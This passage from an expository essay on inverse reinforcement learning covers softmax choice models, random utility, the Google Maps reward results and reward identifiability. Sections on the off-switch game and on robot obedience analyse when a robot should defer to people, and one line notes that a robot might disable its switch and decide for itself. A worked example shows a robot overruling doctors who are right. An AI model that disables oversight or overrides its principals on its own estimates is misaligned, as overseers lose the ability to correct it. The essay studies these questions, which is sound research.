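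Fu, Luo and Levine (2018) tried to keep the reward. In *adversarial inverse reinforcement learning*, the classifier estimates the probability that an action came from the expert as $e^{f}/(e^{f}+\pi)$, where $\pi$ is the imitator's probability for that action. When imitator and expert match, the best answer is one half everywhere, which requires $f = \log\pi$. That is the trivial reward again. They therefore wrote $f$ as

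$$f(s,s') = g(s) + \gamma h(s') - h(s),$$

with one network for $g$ and another for $h$. The second network absorbs the shaping, and $g$ is meant to be the reward.

They tested this on a simulated four-legged ant. After learning a reward from an ant that could run, they shrank and disabled two of its legs, so the old way of moving no longer worked. An ant retrained on the state-only reward $g$ learned to move forward with its remaining legs, though not as well as one trained on the true reward. Rewards that could also depend on actions failed to transfer, much as a reward for pressing red fails after the rewiring. The task suited the method, because a reward for moving forward hardly needs to depend on the legs. Kang and colleagues note that the proof of recovery covers only deterministic transitions. Cao and colleagues add that the original condition on the environment is imprecise, and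 on some readings not sufficient.

### What Google Maps learned about roads

The largest published application, *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, compares several kinds of reward in the same nine metropolitan areas as before, using the Google engineers' hybrid model. The comparison gives an idea of how much a neural network adds. The map is a graph whose links are the permitted moves from one road segment to the next.

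| Reward | Parameters worldwide | Car trips matched exactly |
|---|---|---|
| Travel time with hand-tuned penalties | – | 42.74% |
| Linear in the recorded features | 3,900 | 45.52% |
| Neural network | 144,000 | 46.26% |
| One number for every link | 360 million | 49.26% |
| Neural network plus one number for every link | 360 million | 50.30% |

The neural network alone improved on the linear reward by less than one percentage point. Most of the further gain came from giving every link its own number. The headline improvements of 16% and 24% are relative gains over the hand-tuned penalties. Exact matches rose from 42.8% to 49.6% for cars worldwide, and from 44.8% to 55.6% for mopeds and other two-wheelers, which the engineers could test only in the nine areas.

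Shaping does little harm in this application. On a fixed map without discounting, it changes the total reward of every route between two places by the same amount, so the best route stays the same for any start and destination, even if a road closes. A new road could cause problems, because the engineers would have no trips from which to infer its reward, and a default value might be inconsistent with the shaped values on nearby roads.

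The 360 million fitted rewards, one for each road link, reflect more than drivers' preferences. In Nottingham, the map wrongly marked a convenient route as private property because of a gate that is never closed. The fitted reward on the gated stretch was large and positive, which cancelled the error. Drivers presumably had no special preference for that stretch, but they could see that the gate was open, which the map's features did not record. A separate reward for each link can account for any lasting property of a road, recorded or not, but it does not identify the property. It also cannot represent an accident or a flood that lasts an afternoon.

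The neural network had much less information. Its inputs were recorded properties such as distance, surface, speed limit, road type and a travel time predicted from past traffic. A network can combine such inputs into features that no engineer would have thought of, but it can't recover a fact that none of them reflects. The same limit applies in the doctors' case. If age or medication is on record and related to blood pressure, a network can learn a partial substitute for the missing reading, but two patients with identical records still get identical rewards for each treatment, however large the network is.

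## What the randomness in the formula can mean

Suppose an observer has settled on a reward of 1 for one option, a reward of 0 for another, and a temperature of 1. The softmax rule then gives the first option a probability of $e/(1+e)$, or 73.1%. An agent that chooses it 73.1% of the time fits the rule perfectly, but the fit does not explain why the agent chooses the apparently worse option the other 26.9% of the time. The agent may be making mistakes, have a reason to vary its choices or save effort, or know something the observer does not. Another interpretation is that the probabilities describe only the observer's knowledge.

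### Mistakes

Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the expert tries to maximise reward but can make mistakes. They give each action a probability proportional to $e^{\alpha Q^*(s,a)}$, where $Q^*(s,a)$ is the value of the action if the agent chooses optimally from then on. The number $\alpha$, the inverse of the temperature, represents the observer's confidence in the expert's ability to choose well. On this reading, the temperature measures lack of skill, and mistakes that lose more reward are rarer.

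They tested the method on two imperfect simulated experts. One had learned by trial and error and stopped short of the optimal policy, and the other planned slightly too few steps ahead. On random problems with 10 to 1,000 states, the method inferred rewards closer to the true ones than Ng and Russell's method did. The method therefore tolerates some imperfection, but the test doesn't show that the formula describes how experts err. A planner that looks too few steps ahead makes the same mistake every time it returns to a state, whereas the formula treats each mistake as random and independent of the others.

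### Variety and costly attention

The entropy bonus can be read as giving the agent a reason to vary its choices. This reading is literally true of some programs, because engineers add the bonus during training to keep the program trying different actions. It needs more justification when the agent is a person. Rawat and Rust object that it is not clear why anyone should care about the entropy of their own policy.

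A more plausible motive is to save effort. Zeng, Hong and Garcia (2024), in *Structural Estimation of Markov Decision Processes in High-Dimensional State Space*, describe models in which an agent has a default policy $\pi_0$ and pays for departing from it. The cost is

$$\alpha\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\log\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_0(a\mid s)},$$

where $\alpha$ is now the price of effort. If the default is to choose evenly among $n$ actions, the cost equals $\alpha(\log n - H)$, where $H$ is the entropy of the agent's choice. Deducting it is the same as adding an entropy bonus and subtracting a constant. With options worth 1 and 0 and $\alpha = 1$, choosing the first option 73.1% of the time costs 0.111 and leaves 0.620. Tossing a coin costs nothing but earns only 0.5, and always choosing the first option costs 0.693 and leaves 0.307.

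If the default $\pi_0$ favours one action, the softmax rule makes that action more likely, with probabilities proportional to $\pi_0(a)\,e^{Q(a)/\alpha}$. An observer who assumes a uniform default would then wrongly attribute the expert's habit to the reward.

The economists Matejka and McKay (2015) derived the softmax rule by assuming that gathering information lowers an agent's payoff. In their model, as Rawat and Rust summarise it, the agent does not know what the options are worth and first decides how much to find out. Suppose one option is worth 1 and the other 0, each is equally likely to be the better one, and each nat of entropy removed lowers the payoff by 1. Picking the better option with probability $p$ then lowers the payoff by $\log 2 - H(p)$, where $H(p)$ is the entropy of a choice with probabilities $p$ and $1-p$. The expected payoff after this deduction, $p - \log 2 + H(p)$,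 is highest at $p = 0.731$.

This agent chooses the worse option 26.9% of the time, but avoiding more of these errors would not be worth the effort. The result covers a single decision. Rawat and Rust note that for a sequence of decisions, the model would also have to track the agent's changing beliefs.

### The observer's ignorance

On Jaynes's reading, the probabilities are only a cautious forecast, which the worst-case theorem supports whether or not the agent randomises. Ziebart and colleagues could forecast taxi routes without deciding why the drivers' choices varied. But an observer who wants to know whether the agent's rarer choices are good or bad for it also needs a theory of the agent.

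### Private shocks

The economists' private shocks come from the random utility model that McFadden developed in 1973. In this model, a person always picks the best option, but an observer cannot see everything that determines its value. John Rust extended the model to sequences of decisions in a 1987 study of when to replace bus engines. An observer may know a bus's mileage, for example, while the manager also knows that a mechanic is free that day.

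To get the softmax rule, let each action have a recorded value $Q(a)$ and a private shock $\varepsilon(a)$. The agent takes the action with the highest total. The shocks are independent draws from a *Gumbel distribution*, a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the right. Scaled to have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of about 1.28, it satisfies

$$P(\varepsilon \le x) = \exp\left(-e^{-x-c}\right),$$

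where $c \approx 0.577$ is Euler's constant. Write $S = \sum_b e^{Q(b)}$. The derivation has three steps, which rearrange a proof by Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*.

1. The highest total is at most $x$ only if every total is. Multiplying the probabilities gives
$$P(\max \le x) = \prod_b \exp\left(-e^{Q(b)-x-c}\right) = \exp\left(-S\,e^{-x-c}\right).$$
This is the same Gumbel distribution moved up by $\log S$, so the highest total is $\log S$ on average.

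2. The probability density for action $a$ to have a total of $x$ while every other action has less is
$$e^{Q(a)-x-c}\exp\left(-S\,e^{-x-c}\right) = \frac{e^{Q(a)}}{S}\times S\,e^{-x-c}\exp\left(-S\,e^{-x-c}\right).$$
The part after the multiplication sign is the density of the highest total, which integrates to 1. The agent therefore takes action $a$ with probability $\pi(a) = e^{Q(a)}/S$, which is the softmax rule.

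3. The fraction $e^{Q(a)}/S$ does not depend on $x$, so the size of the highest total is unrelated to which action has it. Whichever action the agent takes, its total is $\log S$ on average. The average shock of an action, given that the agent chose it, is therefore
$$\mathbb{E}[\varepsilon(a)\mid a \text{ chosen}] = \log S - Q(a) = -\log\pi(a).$$

Averaging the last line over the agent's choices gives the entropy, $-\sum_a \pi(a)\log\pi(a)$, so the entropy bonus equals the average shock of the chosen action. With values of 1 and 0, the average shock is 0.313 when the agent takes the first option and 1.313 when it takes the second, because only a large shock can make the second option best. The average over both choices, weighted by their probabilities, is 0.582.

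In a sequence of decisions, the agent doesn't yet know its later shocks, so it values the next state at the average of the highest total it can get there. That average is $\log S$, the log-sum-exp in the soft Bellman equations. Kang proves that the two models therefore have the same action values, policy and distribution of paths, so no one can tell them apart from a record of states and actions. If the shocks are $\lambda$ times as large, the matching entropy bonus is $\lambda$ times the entropy.

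### What the equivalence assumes

The shocks must be added to the recorded values, with one independent draw for each action, all from Gumbel distributions with the same spread. They must be drawn again at every step and not affect which state comes next. A mechanic happening to be free today roughly fits these conditions, but an engine starting to sound rough does not, because it will still sound rough next week.

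Rawat and Rust say that the Gumbel and independence assumptions are restrictive and that economists adopt them largely to make the calculations manageable. Normally distributed shocks, for instance, give no simple formula for the choice probabilities. Researchers can simulate shocks that break the assumptions, but this takes considerable computation.

The blood pressure that the doctors saw but the dataset omitted does not satisfy most of these rules. It persists from one visit to the next, it may affect recovery, and a reading that favours treatment A counts against treatment B. So a doctor who acts on a feature missing from the data may not behave like an agent with Gumbel shocks, and the equivalence with the entropy bonus does not cover every case of missing information.

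### Planning for later choices

The mistake model gives slightly different predictions when one choice leads to another. Ramachandran and Amir's agent may make a mistake now, but it plans as if it will never make another. When applied to routes, this is the action-based model that Ziebart and colleagues criticised for label bias.

Suppose an agent can take a payment of 1 and stop, or go on to the choice between options worth 1 and 0. At a temperature of 1, its first decision depends on how it values the second:

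| Agent | Value of going on | Probability of going on |
|---|---|---|
| Makes mistakes but expects none later | 1 | 50.0% |
| Makes mistakes and expects them later | 0.731 | 43.3% |
| Pays for each departure from an even default | 0.620 | 40.6% |
| Has private shocks or an entropy bonus | 1.313 | 57.8% |

Continuing is most attractive to an agent with private shocks, because the agent can wait to see which option suits it better, and less attractive to an agent for which each further decision takes more effort. The constant that separates the effort model from the entropy bonus therefore matters when the agent can influence how many decisions it will face.

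An observer can use these differences only if they can establish the rewards from something other than the choices. If the payment were worth 0.687 instead of 1, an agent that expected no later mistakes would also continue 57.8% of the time.

### Override or defer

Kang and colleagues argue that it is not critical whether choices are random or driven by unobserved influences, because both models lead to the same inferred rewards. That is correct for inference, but whether a machine that has learned the values 1 and 0 for two options should take over the decision depends on why the agent sometimes picked the second option.

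If those choices are mistakes, the agent earns 0.731 on average, and a machine that always picks the first option earns 1, a gain of 0.269. If they reflect private shocks, the agent earns 0.731 from the recorded values and 0.582 from the shocks, or 1.313 in total. The machine still earns 1, because the shocks average zero when they play no part in the choice, so letting it take over leaves the agent 0.313 worse off.

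The machine could instead copy the agent by choosing at random, with a 73.1% chance of picking the first option. The table gives the average result in each case.

| Reason for the variation | Agent decides | Machine always picks the first option | Machine copies the probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistakes | 0.731 | 1 | 0.731 |
| Costly attention | 0.620 | 1 | 0.731 |
| Taste for variety | 1.313 | 1 | 1.313 |
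| Private shocks | 1.313 | 1 | 0.731 |

Private shocks and a taste for variety fit every record equally well, but they differ in the last column. If a machine supplies the variety, someone who simply likes variety loses nothing, while someone with private shocks loses 0.582 because the machine picks the second option as often as they did but on the wrong occasions. Perfectly imitating how often doctors chose each treatment fails for the same reason.

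If the machine can't tell whether the agent makes mistakes or has private shocks, it should take over only if the probability that mistakes are the explanation is above 53.8%. This threshold is lower when the agent is more predictable. If the options differ by 3, the agent picks the better one 95.3% of the time and the threshold is 25%. If they differ by 0.1, the agent is almost evenly split and the threshold is 93%.

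The numbers depend on the Gumbel assumption. The record shows how often the agent picked the second option but not how much better that option was on those occasions. Under the Gumbel distribution, it was better by about 1.17 on average, but another distribution could give a much smaller or larger loss. The sign of the loss is more certain than its size, because an agent that has better information and always makes the best choice cannot gain from being overruled.

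Common measures of performance can hide whether an agent's variation is error or a response to private shocks. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2026) defines a policy's value as its expected total inferred reward, with no term for shocks or entropy. By this measure, always picking the first option beats the agent's own policy by 0.269, even in a model that attributes the agent's variation to private shocks. The measure works well for comparing two machines, since neither has access to the shocks. But using it to decide whether a machine should replace the agent implicitly treats the agent's variation as error.

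### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, study when a robot should let a person switch it off. The robot proposes an action worth $U$ to the person. It can act at once, switch itself off for a value of 0, or wait and let the person decide. The person knows $U$, but the robot has only a probability distribution for it. If the person allows the action with probability $\pi(U)$, the gain from waiting is

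$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[\pi(U)\,U] - \max\{\mathbb{E}[U],\,0\}.$$

If the person always decides correctly, waiting never leads to a worse outcome, and it is strictly better whenever the robot is unsure whether $U$ is positive or negative. The person stops the action only when it would do harm, so the robot, whose goal is to do what is best for the person, has no reason to prevent this. If the robot is certain of $U$, it should wait only for a person who never errs. For example, the researchers say that a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch.

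Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model people who sometimes err with $\pi(U) = 1/(1+e^{-U/\beta})$, the softmax rule for a choice between $U$ and 0 at temperature $\beta$. With $\beta = 1$, a robot certain that $U = 1$ expects the person to allow the action 73.1% of the time, so $\Delta = 0.731 - 1 = -0.269$. Suppose instead that the person never errs and knows of shocks to the values of both acting and stopping that the robot can't see. The person still allows the action 73.1% of the time, but now $\Delta = 1.313 - 1 = 0.313$. These are the same gain and loss as before, so the robot can't tell from how often people press the switch whether to leave it working.

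In general a person may both know more than the robot and make mistakes. If the robot's belief about $U$ is a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that

$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)] - |\mu|\,P(C),$$

where $\pi'(U)$ is how quickly the person's willingness to allow the action rises with its value, and $C$ is the event that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is the benefit of the person's extra knowledge, and the second is what interventions would cost if they were unrelated to $U$. With $\mu = 1$ and $\beta = 1$, waiting loses about 0.13 when $\sigma = 1$, breaks even near $\sigma = 1.4$ and gains about 0.21 when $\sigma = 2$.

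*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for a robot that estimates a person's utilities from their stated preferences. If the person is not perfectly rational, the robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about those utilities.

The uncertainty can be about facts the person knows rather than what the person wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot with perfect knowledge of the person's utility function could still choose disastrously if it lacked a key fact that the person had. Likewise, everyone may agree that the doctors' patients should recover, while only the doctors know the blood pressure.

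A robot made as uncertain as possible would ask about everything and be of little use, so designers cannot solve the problem that way. In the researchers' simulations, the robot was most valuable when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had. The researchers also assume that the robot can learn about $U$ only from the person's decision. If it had another source of information, it might disable the switch, investigate, and decide for itself.

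A random utility model does not necessarily give the robot a reason to defer. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, replace the person who errs with a rational one whose utility function is random. With some probability this person has the original utility function, and otherwise its exact opposite. The person's behaviour is the same as before, and so is the robot's decision, because the robot still maximises the original utility. If the robot knows that $U = 1$ and the person has the opposite utility 26.9% of the time, waiting still loses 0.269. Whether the robot has a reason to defer depends on whether the random part of the utility counts towards the person's good, which cannot be determined by observing the person's choices.

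### Learning from orders

In *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017), Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues consider a robot that learns a person's reward from the person's orders. At each step the person orders an action, chosen by the softmax rule, so some orders are mistakes. The robot updates its estimate of the reward weights and then either obeys or takes the action that its estimate implies the person would prefer. They prove that, if the robot's model is correct, obeying every order is its best policy only when the person never errs. Otherwise the robot can do better by sometimes disobeying, and as it learns, it comes to follow only the best orders.

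The case for letting a robot disobey is weaker when the robot lacks relevant features. In simulations with ten actions, ten relevant features and a temperature of 2, a robot missing some of the features disobeyed too often and could even do worse than one that obeyed every order. If a person gives an order because of a feature the robot can't see, the robot may take the order for a mistake and overrule it. A robot with irrelevant features obeyed more than necessary but still did better than one that always obeyed, so Milli and colleagues recommend giving a robot too many features rather than too few.

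They also show that a robot using maximum likelihood acts the same whatever temperature it assumes, because a wrong temperature multiplies all its estimated weights by the same number. They count this as an advantage, since the designer doesn't have to measure how often people err. The drawback is that telling such a robot that the person is highly reliable will not make it more obedient.

Milli and colleagues propose a check for missing features. A maximum-likelihood robot that has seen only one order should nearly always agree with that order, since some set of weights usually makes the ordered action the best one. If no weights do, the robot's feature list is probably incomplete. For example, with ten actions and a single feature, only the actions with the most and the least of that feature can be best, so the robot could not explain an order to take any of the other eight. The robot obeys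 for the first ten rounds and counts how many of the orders it would have followed had it seen each one alone. If the share is well below 100%, it continues to obey. In the simulations, a robot with this check did better than one without it when features were missing, and just as well when none were.

The doctors' record would pass this check. With one feature for each treatment, some weights make A the best choice and others make B the best, so the robot can explain any single order. It therefore finds no sign of a missing feature and begins to rely on its own estimate. After enough cases with 25% of patients on A, the robot estimates that B is better and overrules every doctor who orders A, although all of them are right.

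## Which choice patterns hidden features can explain

Hidden features can explain any pattern of choices unless the observer restricts what those features can do, so the explanation is testable only with such restrictions. The private shocks behind the softmax rule are strongly restricted: they don't depend on which options are available, they are independent across options, and they are drawn anew at every decision. Some choice records contradict only one of these restrictions and don't rule out hidden features in general.

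### A number that only the agent sees

Suppose the doctors who give treatment A to a quarter of their patients draw a number $u$ uniformly between 0 and 1 before each decision, then give A if $u < 0.25$ and B otherwise. Each choice is fully determined by $u$, but an observer who cannot see $u$ sees them choose A a quarter of the time.

The construction works for any policy. It divides the interval from 0 to 1 into one piece per action, with length $\pi(a\mid s)$ for action $a$, and the agent takes the action whose piece contains $u$. If $u$ is added to the state and the reward is 1 for that action and 0 for any other, the agent is optimal. The lengths can also depend on the full history, so the construction works for policies with memory too.

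An expert's choices could look random because they depend on a hidden number drawn for no purpose, but such a number is a poor reason to choose a treatment. In 1973 the economist John Harsanyi developed a more plausible version of this idea in game theory. Some games have only a mixed equilibrium, in which the players choose at random with definite probabilities. Suppose a train ticket costs 2, and a passenger caught without one pays 8 instead. If the inspector checks a quarter of the passengers, dodging the fare also costs 2 on average, so passengers are indifferent. If a check costs the inspector 1 and catching a dodger is worth 4, the inspector is indifferent when a quarter of the passengers dodge. These two shares form the equilibrium, but an indifferent inspector could just as well check everybody or nobody, so it is unclear why anyone would keep to them.

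Harsanyi addressed this by giving each player a small private shock. If the cost of a check varies evenly between 0.9 and 1.1, depending on how busy the inspector is, and each passenger's feelings about dodging are worth between $-0.1$ and $0.1$, then each player has a single best action almost every time. The inspector checks when the cost is below 0.951, which happens 25.7% of the time, and 23.8% of passengers dodge. As the shocks shrink, both shares approach 25%. Harsanyi proved that this method, which game theorists call *purification*, can reproduce the mixed equilibria of almost all games with vanishingly small shocks.

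Purification also shows that hidden features can account for all the variation in a record and still hardly matter to the agent. Replacing the inspector's judgement with a suitably biased coin would waste very little, but replacing the doctors' judgement that way would give many patients the wrong treatment. The frequencies alone do not distinguish the two cases. And because any record can be fitted by some hidden number, no record can count against hidden features in general.

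### Adding an option to the menu

The mildest useful restriction on hidden features is that they do not depend on the menu, the set of available options. Let $h$ stand for everything the agent knows and the observer does not, and let $U(x,h)$ be the value of option $x$. If the agent chooses $x$ from a menu that also includes $z$, then $x$ has the highest value on that menu, and the agent would still choose it if $z$ were removed. Every value of $h$ that leads to $x$ on the larger menu therefore also leads to $x$ on the smaller one, so adding an option can never raise the probability of choosing any existing option. Economists call this property *regularity*.

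The full set of conditions comes from the same reasoning. Write $\rho(a,B)$ for the share of choices that go to $a$ on menu $B$, and $q(a,A)$ for the probability that $a$ beats every other option in $A$ and loses to every option outside it. On menu $B$, the agent chooses $a$ whenever the options that beat $a$ all lie outside $B$, so $\rho(a,B)$ is the sum of $q(a,C)$ over all sets $C$ that contain $B$. Solving these equations for $q$ gives a sum over $A$ itself and every larger menu that contains it, with a minus sign whenever the number of added options is odd:

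$$q(a,A) = \sum_{B\,\supseteq\,A} (-1)^{|B|-|A|}\,\rho(a,B) \ \ge\ 0.$$

*Irrational Random Utility Models* (2024) states the theorem about these sums, which are called *Block–Marschak polynomials*. Block and Marschak showed in 1960 that none of them can be negative if a random utility model is true. Falmagne proved the converse in 1978, showing that if none is negative, some distribution of rankings reproduces every share on every menu. The result does not assume any particular distribution for the shocks.

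With three options the inequalities amount to regularity, but with four they are stricter. *Frame-Dependent Random Utility* (Cheung and Masatlioglu, 2025) gives an example in which a shop sells product $a$ to 70% of customers when it features nothing, to 45% when it features either $b$ or $c$, and to 10% when it features both. If featuring a product raises only that product's value, these shares are impossible, even though the share of $a$ falls with each product featured. Featuring $b$ or $c$ alone draws 25% of customers away from $a$, so featuring both can draw away at most 50%, and at least 20% should still buy $a$. The same arithmetic applies if $b$ and $c$ are new products on the menu, where the polynomial is $0.70 - 0.45 - 0.45 + 0.10 = -0.10$.

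In *A Conditional Probability Hierarchy for Stochastic Choice*, Yang and Brandenburger (2026) treat a random chooser as a mixture of deterministic ones. If shares in the mixture can be negative, it can reproduce any choices from any menus, provided there are finitely many options. Hidden features that don't depend on the menu therefore restrict choices only because no type of agent can have a negative share of the population.

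The *decoy effect*, or attraction effect, violates that requirement. Suppose half of a group of buyers choose a sturdy car and half an economical one. The dealer then adds a third car that is worse than the sturdy car in both sturdiness and economy, and the sturdy car's share rises to 55%. For a random utility model to fit, the share of buyers who rank the decoy first, the sturdy car second and the economical car last would have to be minus 5%, which is impossible. Huber and colleagues reported the effect in 1982. *Categorize and randomize* (2024) describes the related *compromise effect*, in which adding a very sturdy car that uses a lot of fuel makes the moderately sturdy one look like a sensible middle choice.

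Under the softmax rule, a new option takes probability from all the others, so softmax mistakes, like private shocks, cannot explain a decoy that raises another option's share. The same is true of any error that acts like noise added to each option's value, as long as the noise does not depend on which other options are available.

Agents who vary their choices deliberately may or may not satisfy regularity. An entropy bonus leads to the softmax rule, which satisfies it. But *Deliberately Stochastic* models agents who randomise because they prefer a mixture to any single option in it, and shows that such agents must violate regularity. For example, someone who likes to combine $x$ with $z$ may never choose $x$ when $z$ is unavailable, but choose it half the time when $z$ is available.

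In *Testing the Random Utility Hypothesis Directly*, McCausland, Davis-Stober and colleagues (2020) tested whether people's choices satisfy the inequalities. They took five lotteries and had 141 participants choose six times from every possible menu of two or more, for 156 choices each. They then compared random utility with a model that left the choice probabilities unrestricted. The evidence strongly favoured random utility for a large majority of participants and was strongly against it for four. This is reassuring for anyone who wants to use hidden features to explain ordinary choices, but it isn't evidence that the participants had hidden reasons, because people who made softmax errors would also satisfy the inequalities.

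### When the menu carries information

A defender of hidden features can reply that the agent learned something from the menu. Luce and Raiffa gave the classic example in 1957. A diner in an unfamiliar restaurant orders salmon when the choice is salmon or steak, then hears that the kitchen also serves snails and frogs' legs, and changes the order to steak. The extra dishes suggest that the cook is skilled enough to prepare a good steak. Adding them to the menu therefore makes steak more attractive, and the diner is sensible to switch.

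The menu can also be correlated with the hidden feature even if no one infers anything from it. Hospitals that stock a third drug may attract more patients with low blood pressure, and treatment A would then be more common where the menu is longer. An observer can rule this out by assigning menus at random, but the agent can still draw conclusions from the menu.

*Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* (2024) gives some support to the reply. In its model, decoys shift choices only between options that are hard to compare, because the agent uses the rest of the menu to judge them. This fits evidence that the decoy effect is weaker when consumers face familiar choices or already have clear preferences, since they have less to learn from a decoy. The evidence isn't decisive, though, because a mere bias might also fade with experience.

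The effect can occur even if the agent learns nothing. *Stochastic Choice, Limited Attention, and Aggregation over Attributes* (2026) derives it from the way an added option changes the ranks of the others. As an illustration, the buyer might add up each car's ranks on sturdiness and economy and choose the car with the lowest total. With two cars, each ranks first on one quality and second on the other, so they tie at 3. If the decoy is sturdier than the economical car, the economical car drops to third on sturdiness and its total rises to 4. The sturdy car stays at 3 and wins, even though the buyer's opinion of each car's qualities has not changed.

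If an option's value may depend on the menu in any way, the observer can draw a new hidden number for each menu, and the explanation again fits any pattern of choices. Cheung and Masatlioglu's model usefully limits this dependence. A display may make a product more attractive, but only the product on display, so some choice patterns can still contradict the model.

### Two buses that differ in colour

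Under the softmax rule, the ratio of two options' probabilities is $e^{Q(a)-Q(b)}$, regardless of what other options are available. Luce made this an axiom in 1959, the *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, and Debreu challenged it a year later. In the usual counterexample, a commuter takes the car half the time and a red bus half the time. The bus company then adds a blue bus, identical except for its color. Softmax gives each option a third, so the car's share falls from 50% to 33%. Most people would expect the car to keep its 50% and the buses to have 25% each.

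Hidden features have no trouble with the expected pattern. A commuter who needs to carry something heavy today has a reason against both buses, and one who wants to read has a reason for both. Regularity holds too, since no share goes up. The pattern contradicts only the assumption that each option has its own independent shock. Economists often drop that assumption with a *nested logit* model, which correlates the shocks within a group. If $\lambda$ runs from 1 for independent shocks to 0 for identical ones, the two buses together get a share of

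$$\frac{2^{\lambda}}{1+2^{\lambda}},$$

which is 67% at $\lambda = 1$, 59% at $\lambda = 0.5$ and close to 50% near $\lambda = 0$.

Choice patterns with near-duplicates are also inconsistent with softmax errors, but not with error in general. A careless commuter might choose between bus and car without much thought and, having chosen the bus, board whichever one comes first. *Categorize and randomize* proposes a rule of this kind, in which the agent picks a category with a probability that does not depend on its contents and then picks an item from it. The model does not restrict the second step, so it also permits decoy effects within a category.

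An observer who ignores this problem will infer the wrong rewards. If the commuter takes the car 50% of the time and each of the two buses 25%, softmax implies that the car's reward is $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ higher than either bus's. With ten colours of bus and the car still at 50%, the difference would be 2.30, even though the commuter's preference for the car is the same.

The difficulty is worse for movements than for buses, since a robot arm can pass an obstacle along endlessly many paths that differ by a millimetre. Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, divide the weight of each path by a measure of how many similar paths there are:

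$$P(\tau) \propto \frac{e^{r(\tau)}}{\sum_{\tau'} s(\tau,\tau')},$$

where the similarity $s$ is 1 for identical paths and falls towards 0 as their features diverge. Applied to the buses, this gives 50%, 25% and 25%. In their user study the rule explained people's choices better than softmax did, and in simulations with a known reward it led to more accurate inference. The modeller still has to decide what counts as similar, which is the same decision that path entropy needed for two routes around a small square.

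### Choices that repeat

The softmax model of a sequence assumes that each step has a new random shock, independent of earlier ones. Suppose instead that half of a doctor's patients have a lasting condition that calls for treatment A, the rest need B, and the dataset omits the condition. Both models can explain why half the patients receive A at any single visit, but they predict different patterns over two visits. With the hidden condition, every patient receives the same treatment both times, whereas independent shocks would change the treatment for about half of them.

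| Treatments at two visits | Independent shocks | One lasting hidden feature |
|---|---|---|
| A, then A | 25% | 50% |
| A, then B | 25% | 0% |
| B, then A | 25% | 0% |
| B, then B | 25% | 50% |

If the hidden feature lasts, each patient's record is twice as probable under the second model, so the records of ten patients are together 1,024 times as probable. In the blood-pressure example, where a quarter of patients receive A, 37.5% of patients would change treatment between two visits if the shocks were independent.

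Independent errors explain the repeated choices no better than independent shocks do, because a doctor who erred at random would not make the same error with the same patient each time. But the repetition could come from either a lasting hidden feature or a lasting bias. The table would be identical if half the doctors preferred A out of habit and each patient saw the same doctor twice. An observer could also reproduce the table by adding the previous treatment to the state, which would replace the hidden condition with a reluctance to switch.

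Comparing a patient's treatment under different doctors helps a little. If the treatment stays the same when the doctor changes, one doctor's habit is not the cause. But doctors can share a bias that responds to something unrecorded. For instance, they might all undertreat patients who complain little, so the pattern would persist across doctors, just as one caused by blood pressure would.

*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. The student probably underestimated the work. An observer who assumed impatience instead might conclude that the student enjoys writing late at night, and a machine built to help might then delete the draft so that the student could enjoy writing it again.

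Softmax inference works when errors are less common than the right choice, but not when a bias makes the wrong choice the most common one. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) cites a proof by Skalse and Abate that, even with unlimited data, the softmax assumption identifies the best policies only if the agent takes the best actions most often.

### Reward, irrationality and simplicity

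Suppose the hospital adds blood pressure to its records, and the doctors turn out to give A to every patient with low pressure and B to everyone else. Blood pressure then explains all the apparent randomness in their choices, but we still can't conclude that they want their patients to recover.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, split an agent into a reward $R$ and a *planner* $p$, a rule that turns any reward into a policy. The planner contains all the agent's skill and all its biases. A pair fits the behaviour if $p(R) = \pi$. For any reward whatever, some planner makes the pair fit, namely the one that ignores its input and always returns $\pi$. The doctors' behaviour therefore fits all of these:

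| What the doctors want | How they choose |
|---|---|
| Recovery | They take the best action |
| The opposite of recovery | They take the worst action for what they want |
| Nothing | They follow the rule about blood pressure regardless |
| To follow the rule about blood pressure | They take whatever pays most at once |

Watching the agent in a second environment does not help here. Rewiring the buttons showed that an agent liked room B, but only if we assume that it pressed buttons to get what it wanted. An agent that hated room B and always did the worst thing for itself would press the same buttons before and after. A machine that acts on the wrong pair can do great damage. Armstrong and Mindermann use a theorem from Everitt and colleagues which shows that, for any policy a machine follows, some possible reward would make it fall short by at least half of the worst possible shortfall.

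The natural response is to prefer the simplest pair. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces the pair, and argue as follows:

1. A program for any fitting pair also yields the policy, because a short extra instruction runs $p$ on $R$. No pair can therefore be much simpler than the policy itself.
2. A program for the policy yields the last two pairs in the table with another short instruction. Those pairs are therefore nearly as simple as any pair can be.
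3. Reversing both the reward and the planner takes two minus signs, so "wants recovery and plans well" and "wants the opposite and plans badly" have nearly the same length.

They also conjecture that the planner-reward pair most people would consider reasonable is much more complex than the simplest pairs. It would have to specify, for example, exactly how much an irrelevant number sways what people will pay, and why the effect is larger for chocolate than for wine. They argue that neither counting a program's running time nor requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex solves the problem.

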